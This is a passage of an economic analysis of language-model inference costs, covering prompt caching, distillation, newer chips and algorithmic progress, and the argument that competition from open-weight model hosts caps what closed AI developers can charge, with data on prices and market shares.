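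If the two gains are independent and generating tokens accounts for the whole cost, together they reduce that cost by about 30%. The next day, OpenAI cut prices by 20% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 80% for GPT-5.6 Luna, and attributed the cuts to efficiency. The published gains could explain Terra's cut but not all of Luna's. The rest of Luna's cut must have come from savings that OpenAI did not quantify, such as better load balancing, or from a lower margin.

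Serving software often improves quickly after a model's release. DeepSeek V4 initially ran badly on AMD's chips, but SemiAnalysis reports that AMD's engineers had improved its performance more than 100-fold by day 26.

### Prompt caching and DeepSeek's figures

Cached tokens are cheap because the host reuses their stored KV cache and skips most of the computation. Coding agents benefit most because they resend the whole conversation at every step. A change near the beginning would make the cache for everything after it unusable, so OpenAI's agent software adds new material only at the end.

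DeepSeek has twice published operating data that show how much work caching saves.

| | February 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | V3 and R1 | V4.1 Flash |
| Chips | Nvidia H800 | Huawei Ascend 950 |
| Period covered | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Input tokens found in the cache | 56.3% | 97.2% |
| Output speed for each user, tokens per second | 20 to 22 | 138 |
| Revenue per chip-hour at list prices | $12.91 | 118 yuan (about $17) |

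Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* gives the earlier figures for DeepSeek's serving costs. In one day, DeepSeek processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens, using an average of 1,814 chips. At an assumed rental rate of $2 per chip per hour, the total cost was $87,072. That is $0.11 per million input and output tokens combined, or $0.52 per million output tokens if the whole cost is assigned to output.

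At R1's list prices, these tokens would have brought in $562,027, a markup of 545%, or a gross margin of about 85%. Actual revenue was lower because V3 was cheaper than R1 and DeepSeek did not charge for all of the usage.

In newer data from iFeng's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), each chip assigned to reading prompts could process 26,000 new input tokens per second, or 930,000 including those already in the cache. Caching let the same chip handle 36 times as much input. This is probably close to the most caching can do, since the average request contained 98,000 input tokens and nearly all of them were already cached. *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the figures cover only two hours. DeepSeek calculated the revenue at off-peak prices but gave no hourly cost for the Huawei chips, so its margin is unknown.

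### Smaller models and newer chips

The largest savings come from replacing a model with a much smaller one that does the same job. Developers often do this by distillation, which means training a small model on a larger model's answers. OpenAI gives an example from BrowseComp, a test of searching the web for obscure facts. GPT-5.5 scored 84.36% at a cost of $33.27. Three months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 84.04% for $1.33, before the 80% price cut. That is a 25-fold drop in what the customer pays, but OpenAI has not published what either run cost to serve, or how much of Luna's ability came from distillation.

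Very small models can handle simple tasks. In *Large Databases Need Small, Open-Weight Language Models*, Glenn (2026) ran a set of database queries with a version of Google's open-weight Gemma 4 on a consumer graphics card that rents for $0.18 an hour. The queries cost $0.58, compared with an average of $226.64 for other systems that used Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some of the difference came from Glenn's software, which avoids unnecessary calls to the model. The small model matched or beat closed alternatives 57% of the time and was weaker on images and audio.

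Newer chips have also reduced costs, especially for fast service. Nvidia's GB200 costs its owner 59% more per hour than an H100 but produces far more tokens. SemiAnalysis' figures for DeepSeek R1 show the owner's cost in dollars per million tokens.

| Tokens per second for each user | H100 | GB200 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | $0.59 | $0.082 | 7 |
| 77 | $1.45 | $0.091 | 16 |
| 100 | $2.18 | $0.11 | 20 |

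The exact ratios depend on the test. In SemiAnalysis's comparison with the newer GB300, the H100 costs $1.19 at only 40 tokens per second, twice the table's figure for 54 tokens per second. Still, the gain is much larger than in earlier generations. For the V100, A100 and H100, Erdil estimated that each new chip raised speed by about 25% at the same cost per token.

### How much of the decline comes from algorithms

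Lower margins can reduce prices only until they reach cost, but technical progress can keep reducing them for longer. Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by looking at open-weight models, since competition among their many hosts should keep prices close to cost. They divided the price decline for these models by the improvement in hardware, using an estimate that the cost of a given amount of chip performance falls 30% a year, or 1.4-fold. They attributed the rest to algorithms, which they defined broadly to include better training data, distillation and mixture-of-experts designs.

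| Annual reduction in cost, best-value models | Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | Competition mathematics (Mock AIME) |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 3.2× | 3.3× |
| Hardware | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| Additional decline when closed models are included | 1.2× | 2.5× |
| Total | 5.3× | 11.7× |

The factors multiply to give the total. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the additional decline to thinner margins, which would make margins a minor factor for science questions and a large one for mathematics.

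The threefold figure for algorithms is uncertain, with 90% confidence intervals of 1.5 to 6.8 for science and 1.4 to 7.9 for mathematics. It applies only to the best-value models. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model, the estimate fell to 1.9 for mathematics and 0.85 for science, meaning that costs for science rose slightly after the hardware adjustment. The best-value estimate is more relevant to buyers who choose the cheapest suitable model, but it is a poor guide to the typical new release.

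The method also counts any unexplained fall in price as algorithmic progress. It will therefore overstate that progress if hosts of open-weight models cut their margins, or if chips improve at inference faster than the general 30% trend. The GB200 results suggest that chips sometimes do. An earlier analysis by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues avoided part of the hardware problem by comparing old and new models at the prices hosts charged in mid-2025, when all the models could run on current chips. Using different benchmarks, it estimated progress at 3- to 10-fold a year. Threefold is a reasonable central estimate, but the evidence would also fit twofold or fivefold.

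### Whether reasoning is a lasting burden

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that the industry's turn to reasoning models will keep inference expensive. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) summarizes Ord's argument and replies to it. Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces what works. Ord thinks this training helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs. If so, users get the benefit only by paying for more tokens each time they use the model, and developers can't spread that cost over many users as they can the cost of training.

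Ord also argues that reinforcement learning gives poor returns. OpenAI's charts for its first reasoning model, o1, show accuracy on a mathematics test rising from about 20% to 80% with 100 times more computation at inference. Accuracy rose only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times more computation for reinforcement learning. That is about half the gain, so matching the 60-point rise through training would take two 100-fold increases, or 10,000 times more computation.

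Epoch AI agrees that harder tasks often require more steps, and that using more inference is frequently the cheaper way to improve results. Its main objection is that the cost of a given capability falls quickly, which it estimates very roughly at 5- to 10-fold a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later.

Newer models also use fewer tokens to get the same results. In April 2025, o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to solve about 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to solve the same share. Its tokens were more expensive, but the total cost still fell about threefold in eight months.

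Epoch AI is also skeptical of the 10,000-fold estimate. OpenAI removed the numbers from the computation axis of its charts, and the slopes are based on only a few points. Better training methods can also change the slope. In one study of reinforcement learning, performance improved more than twice as fast with added computation under a newer method as under an older one, although at a much smaller scale than o1.

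Epoch AI's reply is convincing for a company that wants the same work done each year. The BrowseComp result, from a few months later, also shows a cost falling quickly. But Ord's argument still holds for a company that always moves to harder tasks, since its bill can rise even as each old task gets cheaper.

Epoch AI also warns that the decline in cost may slow. Models below some minimum size probably can't be good general agents, however well developers distill them. Heavily distilled models also seem more brittle, and they do especially well on benchmarks, so the measured decline may overstate the savings on real work.

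### Closed developers and specialist hosts

A large closed developer has cost advantages in serving its models. It can buy chips at lower prices, keep them busy with its own traffic and use idle ones for research. It can also design the model, the draft model and the kernels to work together. Perhaps most important, it can train its models to finish a task with fewer tokens, a saving that a company hosting someone else's model can't easily match.

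Scale probably matters less than it seems, because the savings from larger batches run out quickly. The small model Patil studied came within 2% of its lowest cost at 50 requests per second on a single chip. Large mixture-of-experts models need more traffic, but Erdil's most efficient setup for DeepSeek-V3 used 54 H100s and a batch of 247 requests. Renting those chips for a year at $2 per chip-hour would cost less than $1 million. A specialist host can afford that if it attracts steady demand, but with dozens of hosts competing to serve the same model, some probably don't attract it.

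Specialist hosts also get much of their technology free. DeepSeek published the code it uses to serve V4.1 Flash on Huawei's chips, and any host can use open-source serving software such as vLLM. A host can also choose whichever open-weight model is cheapest to run for a particular job, while a closed developer has only its own models to choose from.

Closed developers don't publish the size of their models or what each one costs to run, so outsiders can only estimate their margins. In *Are frontier labs making 80+% gross margins on LLM inference?*, Lee uses DeepSeek's data from 2025 to estimate what other developers might earn. The result depends on how similar their models are to DeepSeek's. If a closed model costs ten times as much to run as DeepSeek's did, or about $5.20 per million output tokens, the gross margin at GPT-6.2 Astra's list price of $40 would be 87%, before counting any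 payment for input. If it costs 50 times as much, the margin on output would be 35%.

Researchers can infer some things about closed models from how they behave. Epoch AI found that response times rose much less steeply with prompt length for Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus than for OpenAI's GPT models, which suggests that Anthropic uses a design that needs less computation for long prompts. This is a clue about relative costs, but researchers can't convert it into dollars without knowing the models' sizes and the chips they run on.

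If the seller isn't losing money, a model's list price is a rough upper limit on the cost of serving it. OpenAI's list prices for uncached input and output on GPT-6 Luna are lower than DeepSeek's off-peak prices for V4.1 Flash. Unless OpenAI is subsidizing Luna, it can serve a small model at a cost low enough to compete with open weights. Prices for the largest closed models are so far above any plausible serving cost that they are little help in estimating it.

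## The argument that open weights cap what closed developers can charge

The main reason to expect a limit on closed developers' prices is that buyers have an alternative. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Many hosts sell the same open-weight model, and they compete its price down towards serving cost.
2. Buyers can switch from a closed model to an open-weight one.
3. The open-weight model is nearly as good for the buyer's task.
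4. A closed developer can therefore charge only what the open alternative costs, plus what the extra quality is worth to the buyer (the quality premium), plus what switching would cost.

In this argument, the most a closed developer can charge depends on what the buyer could get elsewhere, not on the developer's own serving cost. That cost determines how much the developer earns at that price.

### Price competition among hosts

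The number of hosts on OpenRouter had grown from 27 to 90 by December 2025, and 14 open-weight models each had ten or more hosts. Prices for open-weight models also change more often. Demirer and colleagues found that a host changed the price of an open-weight model in 5.5% of weeks, or about once every 18 weeks, compared with 1.8% of weeks for closed models. Weighted by usage, the gap was much wider, at 10.5% against 0.9%.

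But the prices have not converged, though they should if buyers treated every host's output as the same product. Demirer and colleagues measured the spread with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. It was usually close to zero for closed models, probably because resellers' contracts require uniform prices, but reached 1.7 in some cases for open-weight models. Four hosts charging $0.10 and a fifth charging $2.00 would produce about that much variation.

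Chinese data show a different pattern. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied hosts on AI Ping, a Chinese routing service, in the last quarter of 2025. Several of the researchers work for the company behind AI Ping, a conflict of interest they disclose. For popular models, most hosts' list prices were within 5% of the developer's official price. Hosts could have ended up there because competition pushed prices down to cost or because they copied the developer's price list. DeepSeek's gross margin of about 85% at list prices showed that the official price can be well above cost. Some hosts did charge less. For about 1.5 million requests to the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, choosing among hosts lowered the bill from 7,355 yuan to 4,577, a saving of 38%.

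Buyers also respond less to price than premise 1 suggests. Demirer and colleagues estimate that a host lost about 1.1% of its tokens when its price rose 1% relative to other hosts of the same model. It would lose far more if buyers saw the hosts as interchangeable. Under a standard economic formula, a seller's most profitable gross margin is 1 divided by the price elasticity, so this estimate, taken at face value, implies a margin of about 90%. Few hosts could sustain that margin against twenty rivals. The estimate covers only short-run responses, and OpenRouter's software sometimes chooses the host for the buyer. Still, the estimate suggests that many buyers don't look for the cheapest host.

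Even intense competition won't always push the price down to the cheapest host's cost. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (Rontogiannis, Artola Velasco and Gomez Rodriguez, 2026) gives an example with two equally good sellers. One charges $0.06 per token and has a cost of $0.01, while the other charges $0.07 and has a cost of $0.04. If they compete for a customer, the first seller only has to lower its price to $0.04, because the second would lose money by going any lower, and it keeps a profit of $0.03 per token.

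Rontogiannis and colleagues then simulated auctions among hosts of small open-weight models. The winner earned 10% above its cost when the next qualified host was almost as cheap and 71% when it was not. These percentages only illustrate the mechanism, because the costs were derived from list prices rather than real cost data. Buyers benefit when several hosts have similar chips and software, since the second-lowest cost is then close to the lowest.

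### Why identical weights sell at different prices

*You Cannot Pick a Provider from the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested what buyers get for paying more by sending the same tasks to competing hosts of six open-weight models and comparing the results for 18 combinations of model and task. For a single model, the most expensive host charged up to 8.8 times as much as the cheapest, and the slowest took up to 68 times as long as the fastest.

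In larger tests, more expensive hosts tended to be faster for every combination of model and task, with a median rank correlation of −0.61 between price and response time. Price had almost no relationship with accuracy (0.05) or availability (0.00). Part of the price spread therefore reflects the higher cost of fast service.

Accuracy varied a lot on harder tasks. Eleven hosts of Llama 3.3 70B scored between 40% and 75% on the same kind of mathematics problem. The samples were small, so differences of a few points mean little, but a 35-point gap is hard to dismiss. A low-scoring host may have stored the weights at lower precision or set up its software badly. One host of this model did almost as well as the others on knowledge questions but failed badly on multi-step reasoning, so a buyer who tested only knowledge would have missed the problem.

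Reliability also differs between hosts. Li and colleagues found that some hosts responded slowly to fewer than 0.3% of requests, while others did so for nearly 5%. Some hosts reported success but returned an empty answer, which makes the failure hard for a customer's software to detect.

He and colleagues compared several ways of choosing a host. They counted a host as good enough if its accuracy was within five percentage points of the best host's.

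| Choice of host | Average cost (cheapest = 1) | Share of cases below the quality floor |
|---|---|---|
| Always the cheapest | 1.00 | 28% |
| Always the most expensive | 3.67 | 17% |
| The cheapest that passed the tests | 1.57 | 0% |

The last row is optimistic because the same measurements were used to choose the hosts and to score them. When He and colleagues chose hosts from one round of tests and scored them on a later one, all nine choices still passed, although up to 22% failed under other thresholds. At equal quality, the cheapest good host cost a median of 50% less than the most expensive host. In a 36-hour live trial, their software moved traffic from a host charging $1.04 per million tokens to one charging $0.21, which cut the total bill by 57% after paying for the tests.

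These savings are largest for buyers who can wait. Requiring a response within ten seconds raised the cost of the cheapest good host by 19%. A one-second limit raised it 2.6-fold, and in half the cases no good host could meet that limit. Premise 1 therefore holds best for buyers who can wait and who test the hosts, while others pay well above the lowest price or risk poor results.

### What it costs to switch

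Switching costs are everything a buyer spends to move from one model to another, apart from the new model's price. The technical change can be very small. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examined open-source applications that had to replace a model that its developer was withdrawing. The table gives the median size of the change.

| Kind of application | Share of migrations | Files changed | Lines changed |
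|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 78% | 2 | 6 |
| Agents or tool use | 13% | 5 | 63 |
| Document retrieval | 8% | 7 | 155 |
| Fine-tuned model | 2% | 14 | 693 |

Fine-tuning is extra training that adapts a model to a particular job. It creates the most work because the customer has to repeat it on the new model.

Counting lines of code leaves out most of the testing. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), which describes a method for changing models in commercial products, explains that prompts are tied to the model they were written for. A company has to adapt its prompts before it can judge a new model fairly, then check quality, speed and cost for its existing customers. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the makers of an application called Tursio found the effort significant even after building a set of test cases. Some of their prompts grew from a few lines to a page.

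Switching also depends on compatibility. Li and colleagues tested 18 hosts and found that, for a given model, an average of 12 supported OpenAI's request format but fewer than four supported Anthropic's. A program written for Claude can therefore switch to fewer hosts without modification.

A buyer pays most of these costs once, so they add less to the price of each task as volume grows. If switching costs $20,000 in staff time, that is $0.20 per task for a company with 100,000 tasks and $0.002 for one with 10 million. This makes large customers harder to overcharge, though their systems may also be more complicated to change.

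Closed developers also weaken the protection they get from switching costs when they retire models, which *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* says happens roughly every 12 months. The customer then has to rewrite and retest prompts anyway, so the added cost of choosing an open-weight model is only the difference between migrating to it and migrating to another closed model. A new customer has no switching cost. A customer already using an open-weight model would face that cost by moving to a closed one, so the closed developer has to charge less to win the business.

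### The ceiling for one task

The buyer's full cost for a task is the bill for the model plus the expected cost of failure. A buyer who already uses the closed model will stay as long as its full cost is no higher than the open model's full cost plus the cost of switching. Rearranging gives the most the closed developer can charge:

closed cost ≤ open cost + difference in value + switching cost

Each term is an amount per task, and the difference in value is:

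(closed success rate − open success rate) × cost of a failure

Suppose the open model costs $0.40 per task and succeeds 90% of the time, the closed one succeeds 97% of the time, and switching is free. If a failure costs $20, the seven-point difference is worth $1.40 per task, so the ceiling on the closed model's price is $1.80. If a failure costs $1, the difference is worth $0.07 and the ceiling is $0.47. The table adds two more cases and assumes the closed model costs $0.30 per task to serve.

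| Cost of a failure | Ceiling per task | Developer's gross margin at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $0.41 | 26% |
| $1 | $0.47 | 36% |
| $20 | $1.80 | 83% |
| $100 | $7.40 | 96% |

The developer can therefore earn a thin margin on routine work and a very high one on work where mistakes are expensive, even with the same model. If the model cost $0.50 to serve, the developer would lose money on the tasks in the first two rows and have to leave them to open-weight models.

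In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) compared models by putting dollar values on mistakes, delays and unanswered questions. On difficult mathematics problems, reasoning models were the better choice once a mistake cost more than $0.01. Zellinger and Thomson concluded that companies automating meaningful work should usually choose the most powerful model, because errors probably cost much more than running it. This depends on how much more often the stronger model succeeds. If the gap is seven percentage points, paying an extra $1 per task makes sense once a failure costs about $14, but if the gap is one point, a failure has to cost $100.

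The ceiling also falls if the buyer can catch failures cheaply. Suppose an automatic test finds every mistake at no cost, as a good set of software tests nearly does, and the buyer tries again after each failure. A success from the open model then costs $0.40 ÷ 0.90, or $0.44 on average, and the closed developer can charge no more than $0.43 per attempt. This assumes each attempt has the same chance of success. If the open model always fails on the same tasks, the buyer could send only those to the closed model, which would then get a tenth of the work. In such a system, called a cascade, the cheap model's undetected mistakes get through. Zellinger and Thomson found that a single large model often did better than a cascade when a mistake cost as little as $0.10.

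Two models with the same price ceiling per task can have very different ceilings per token if one uses fewer tokens. If the open model uses 400,000 tokens at $1 per million and the closed one needs only 200,000, the closed developer can charge $9 per million tokens under the $1.80 ceiling per task. Even if both models had the same success rate, the closed developer could charge $2 per million, twice the open price, without costing the buyer more.

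A speed requirement raises the ceiling by making the open alternative more expensive. If a one-second limit increases the open model's cost 2.6-fold, as in the tests by He and colleagues, that cost rises from $0.40 to about $1.05, and the ceiling rises from $1.80 to about $2.45.

Actual prices can be lower than the ceiling. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models the fee as a bargain in which the developer gets its serving cost plus a share of what the customer gains over its next-best option. Open weights improve that option and so lower the fee. With equal bargaining power, the price in the $20 example would be $1.05, halfway between the $0.30 serving cost and the $1.80 ceiling. Small customers usually have to accept the list price.

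Competition among closed developers may also push prices below the ceiling set by open-weight models. In Tsoy's model, rival developers that cannot lock in their customers compete until none earns a surplus from any customer. An open-weight model limits prices most when there are few closed competitors or when they avoid competing on price.

### Cheap versions beside expensive ones

A developer can't see what a failure would cost each customer, and charging everyone the same price forgoes profit. Suppose customers have 900 routine tasks with a price ceiling of $0.47 each and 100 difficult ones with a ceiling of $1.80 each, and serving each task costs $0.30. At $0.47, the developer sells all 1,000 and makes a profit of $170. At $1.80, it sells only the difficult ones and makes $150.

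The usual solution, which economists call versioning, is to sell several qualities of a product so that customers sort themselves. Suppose the developer adds a small model that succeeds 90% of the time, costs $0.10 to serve and sells for $0.40, the same as the open model. If the developer wins the routine tasks, it earns $270 on them and $150 on the difficult ones, or $420 in total.

A cheap version normally takes some sales from the expensive one, but a small model that only matches the open one doesn't, because customers could already buy the same quality at the same price from a host. A small model that is better than the open one would take sales from the large model. If it succeeded 95% of the time at $0.40, the ceiling on the large model's price for difficult tasks would fall from $1.80 to $0.80. A developer with no closed competitors would therefore want its cheap model to match open-weight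 models but not be much better. In practice, another closed developer may offer a better cheap model first.

Anthropic and OpenAI both fit this pattern, with top models that cost 80 times as much per token as their smallest ones. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on competition policy, lists other ways sellers divide the market: speed tiers, context limits, tool use, batch processing and controls for large organizations.

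Usage data support the idea that buyers need different levels of quality. In late 2025, Demirer and colleagues found that programmers on OpenRouter used the most capable models on average and translators the least capable. Buyers doing search engine optimization paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens, compared with $0.17 for translation. Legal users paid only $0.16, although legal mistakes can be very expensive. They may have used cheap models for low-risk work such as sorting documents, but the example shows that a buyer's field is a poor guide to the cost of a failure.

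### How long a premium lasts

The quality premium lasts until an open-weight model can do the same task equally well. In the $20 example, when an open model reaches 97% at the same price as before, the ceiling falls from $1.80 to $0.40, and the closed developer's profit per task falls from $1.50 to $0.10.

This makes the open-closed lag important for recovering the cost of training. If training cost $1 billion, the developer needs to sell 667 million tasks at a profit of $1.50 each, but 10 billion at $0.10. To recover its money before the premium disappears, it has to sell 111 million tasks a month if the lag is six months, or 222 million a month if the lag is three.

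A developer that releases a new closed model can charge a premium again, but usually a smaller one for the same task. If the open model now succeeds 97% of the time and the new closed model 99.5%, the difference is worth $0.50, down from $1.40. Even with a perfect model, the developer could charge a premium of only $0.60. The premium on any fixed task shrinks as success rates approach 100%, even if the lag never changes. To keep its margins high, a closed developer has to keep finding valuable tasks that open-weight models often fail.

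Not all customers leave as soon as an open model catches up. Li and colleagues found that the older Qwen2.5-72B stayed in use after newer Qwen models came out, and suggest that companies keep versions they have already tested. But turnover is fast on OpenRouter, where none of the ten most popular models in December 2025 had been available in February of that year.

When customers do switch, they may choose a newer model from the same developer. After Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Demirer and colleagues found that use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of other companies' models fell little. They also found that most closed models kept their launch price while on sale. If the cap on what closed developers can charge falls, customers may therefore move to a new model at a better price while the old model's list price stays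 the same.

### Objections

In *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, the blogger whoisnnamdi argues that buyers care about much more than a model's intelligence and price. Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar test scores, yet they accounted for less than 30% of token use on OpenRouter at the end of 2025. Demirer and colleagues found in their regressions that test scores alone explained only 10% of the variation in prices, and that adding the developer's identity to a fuller set of factors explained another 13%. whoisnnamdi attributes much of the rest to reliability, support, privacy, reputation and how well a model works with other tools.

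The difference in value that sets the ceiling can include these benefits, though some of them don't require a closed model. Uptime, support and privacy terms depend on the company running the model, so a host can offer them with open weights at a higher price. A developer's reputation is harder for a host to supply. But if benefits can be added without limit, the formula can explain any price. The argument can be tested only if someone estimates the value of the extra quality separately from the price, for example by measuring success rates and failure costs on a company's own tasks, and then checks whether the company pays more than the ceiling.

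Another objection is that many customers buy a finished product, such as a coding assistant, and never compare token prices. The product may store their past work and connect to their company's systems. OpenRouter describes a related "glass slipper" effect, in which customers build their systems around the first model that solves a difficult problem for them. Both would raise switching costs, perhaps by a lot.

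The ceiling still applies, but to the price of the whole product. A rival can build a competing assistant on open weights without buying tokens from the company it competes with. This matters because, as *The Inference Bottleneck* points out, a closed developer could give competing applications slower service or lower priority in ways that outsiders can't easily see. New customers also limit how much a developer can exploit existing ones, as long as both pay the same public price. This protection is weaker where large customers negotiate separate contracts.

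The deepest objection is that training a leading model is nearly all sunk cost, meaning money a developer can't recover, while the theory behind the argument assumes almost none. In a contestable market, where competitors can enter and leave with almost no sunk costs, even a monopolist has to keep its price near cost, because a high price would attract new competitors. Alderson's *Open weights are quietly closing up* applies this idea to AI and predicts that a huge number of people would switch to open-weight models if the leading developers raised prices fivefold overnight, though it acknowledges that training costs are nearly all sunk.

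Hosting is much closer to what the theory requires. A firm can download the weights, rent chips by the hour, and stop renting if the business fails, although it may struggle to find chips when capacity is short. A closed developer that raises its price therefore faces competition from hosts that didn't have to pay for training. The theory fits the sale of existing models fairly well, but it gives no reason to expect anyone to train new ones.

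Alderson compares open-weight models to generic drugs, which push drug companies to lower prices on old treatments and earn their profits from new ones. Generic manufacturers can keep copying new drugs as patents expire, but hosts can sell a better model only if its developer releases the weights, and Alderson thinks developers are becoming less willing to do so. If releases stopped, hosts could keep selling the models they already had, which would still limit what closed developers could charge for tasks those models do well. But closed developers could charge more for harder tasks as their own models improved.

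## Evidence on prices and market shares of open and closed models

Open-weight models are much cheaper than closed models with similar test scores, yet in 2025 most traffic on OpenRouter went to closed models. By mid-2026 open-weight models were processing most of the tokens there, and by that fall developers of closed models were undercutting DeepSeek with small models. This is roughly what we would expect if open-weight models capped the price of closed ones, but the same data suggest that many buyers don't see the two as close substitutes.

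### The price gap

Demirer and colleagues estimated the price gap between open and closed models with a regression on the list prices of 152 models. The regression predicts the logarithm of a model's input price from its test scores, age, developer, maximum prompt length, whether it can reason and whether its weights are open. The coefficient on open weights is −2.00, so an open-weight model's input price is about 13.5% (e^−2.00) of a comparable closed model's. It is therefore 87% lower, a figure rounded to 90% in the paper's abstract.

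The standard error is large enough that the true discount could be anywhere from 67% to 94%, but regressions with other control variables all give discounts between 85% and 91%. The 87% estimate controls for the developer, so it relies on companies that sell both open and closed models. These companies also charge less for their open models, so the reputation of a few closed developers can't explain the whole gap.

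Nagle and Yue found that from May to September 2025, open-weight models cost on average 16% as much per token as closed ones, weighting prices by use and taking the cheapest host of each model. That is a sixfold gap, though their average prices for that summer, $0.23 and $1.86 per million tokens, imply an eightfold one. The open models scored about 90% as high on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Nagle and Yue attribute most of the price difference to competition among hosts. Open-weight models with more hosts tended to be cheaper, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). Closed models may also cost more to run, which would explain some of the difference.

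A newer comparison is *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026), a post on the automated statistics blog The Stochastic Parrot. Among 358 models on OpenRouter in November 2026, the median closed model cost $1.98 per million tokens and the median open one $0.35, a ratio of 5.6 with no adjustment for quality. The post also concludes that the gap hasn't changed since 2023, but its data can't show that, because it sorted models by release date and used November 2026 prices for all of them, not their prices at release. Even taken at face value, its confidence interval ranges from the gap shrinking by 46% a year to growing by 29% a year.

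The price gap between open and closed models has narrowed among the most capable models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares two Chinese models that came close to the best closed models at release. In January 2025, DeepSeek R1 cost about 4% as much as OpenAI's o1-preview ($0.55 versus $15 per million input tokens, and $2.19 versus $60 per million output tokens). In July 2026, Kimi K3 cost 50% to 60% as much as GPT-5.6 Sol.

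The difference in cost per task was smaller still. Artificial Analysis's tests cost $2,437 on Kimi K3 and $3,443 on Sol, so Kimi was 29% cheaper, but it generated tokens half as fast. (Kimi's higher cost in the later comparison with GPT-6 Astra appears to come from a newer version of the tests.) Slightly weaker models were far cheaper, whether or not their weights were open. The tests cost $712 on the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $640 on xAI's closed Grok 4.5.

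### The $24.8 billion estimate

Closed models processed about 80% of the tokens in Nagle and Yue's data despite costing much more. Nagle and Yue simulated what buyers would have saved by switching to open models. For each closed model in each week from June through August 2025, they looked for an open-weight model that scored higher on a benchmark and cost less per token. If they found one, they called the closed model "dominated" and moved all of its traffic to the open one in the simulation.

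For example, Alibaba's Qwen 235B scored 75% on GPQA and cost $0.18 per million input tokens. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 67% and cost $2.00, but buyers used it far more. Nagle and Yue repeated the exercise with four benchmarks, choosing among several open alternatives by the highest score, the lowest price or the best ratio of the two. Spending fell by 57% to 80%, with a median of 70.6%.

They then applied this percentage to the whole market. Starting from a survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, they estimated that buyers would spend $35.1 billion on inference through APIs in 2025, so the savings would be 70.6% of that, or $24.8 billion. Other assumptions give savings of $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

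The market size is the weakest part of this calculation. Nagle and Yue treat Menlo's figure of about $8.6 billion as spending during the first half of 2025 and project rapid growth for the rest of the year. Demirer and colleagues say the same survey showed spending rising from $3.5 billion at the start of the year to $8.4 billion by the middle, which seems more like an annual rate. If so, the market may have been closer to $8 billion and the savings closer to $6 billion. The two alternative methods produce even larger markets, but one of them implies that OpenAI earned only about 4% of all API spending. That is hard to believe, and the low share probably reflects OpenAI's customers rarely buying through OpenRouter.

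The simulation also compares prices per token, so it overstates the savings wherever the open model needs more tokens for the same task. When Nagle and Yue instead simulated removing open-weight models from the market, costs for users of those models rose by only $350 million to $1.23 billion, because cheap closed models could replace most of the open ones. Many buyers of dominated models could therefore have saved money without open weights, by moving to a newer closed model.

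Choosing a dominated model may still be sensible, because the model is worse only on the measures in the data. Much of the dominated traffic went to popular models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A programmer may care more about how reliably a model uses tools than how well it answers science questions. Some companies also need a supplier they can hold legally responsible. Nagle told MIT Sloan that switching costs are a valid reason to stay with a closed model and that the $25 billion estimate leaves them out. In the price-ceiling formula, all these considerations raise what a closed developer can charge.

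Other reasons look more like mistakes. Some companies told Nagle and Yue that using an open model would expose their data to competitors. Others worried that foreign agents could read what they sent to a Chinese model, even one running on their own machines. Buyers may also not know that a better model exists, because new ones are released so often.

Nagle and Yue estimated that open-weight models received 63% to 88% less use than closed models with the same price and scores. They couldn't tell how much of this gap came from good reasons for avoiding open-weight models and how much from bad ones. A big enough saving can overcome reluctance to use open-weight models. Taboga cites Lindy, a start-up that reportedly moved all of its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

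### Market shares

Estimates of the open-weight share in 2025 differ even for the same marketplace. In Demirer and colleagues' data, it rose from about 25% of OpenRouter's tokens in January to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December as xAI's closed Grok Code Fast 1 became popular. They say in their introduction that the share was consistently below 30%, which contradicts the August figure. Nagle and Yue found a weekly share of 15% to 30% over a period that includes August. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for OpenRouter, used the company's internal records and put the share at about one-third in late 2025. The studies may differ in how they count free requests and models they can't classify.

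The change in 2026 was much larger than these disagreements. Tunguz, in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, reported that open-weight models had 69.1% of OpenRouter's tokens in a snapshot from around mid-2026. This percentage covers only models labeled open or closed in the data, so open-weight models' share of all tokens could be different.

Taboga's figures make it believable, though. In the week beginning July 20, closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI processed 23% of all tokens on OpenRouter. Open-weight models and closed models from smaller developers processed the other 77%. According to Kitson, open-weight models also gained share on Vercel's AI Gateway. They processed 56% of tokens there in August, their first majority, and the average price per token fell by 23.2%.

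| Period | Open-weight share of tokens | Marketplace | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to September 2025 | 21% | OpenRouter | Nagle and Yue |
| Late 2025 | About 33% | OpenRouter | Aubakirova and colleagues |
| December 2025 | 25% | OpenRouter | Demirer and colleagues |
| Mid-2026 | 69% of classified tokens | OpenRouter | Tunguz |
| August 2026 | 56% | Vercel | Kitson |

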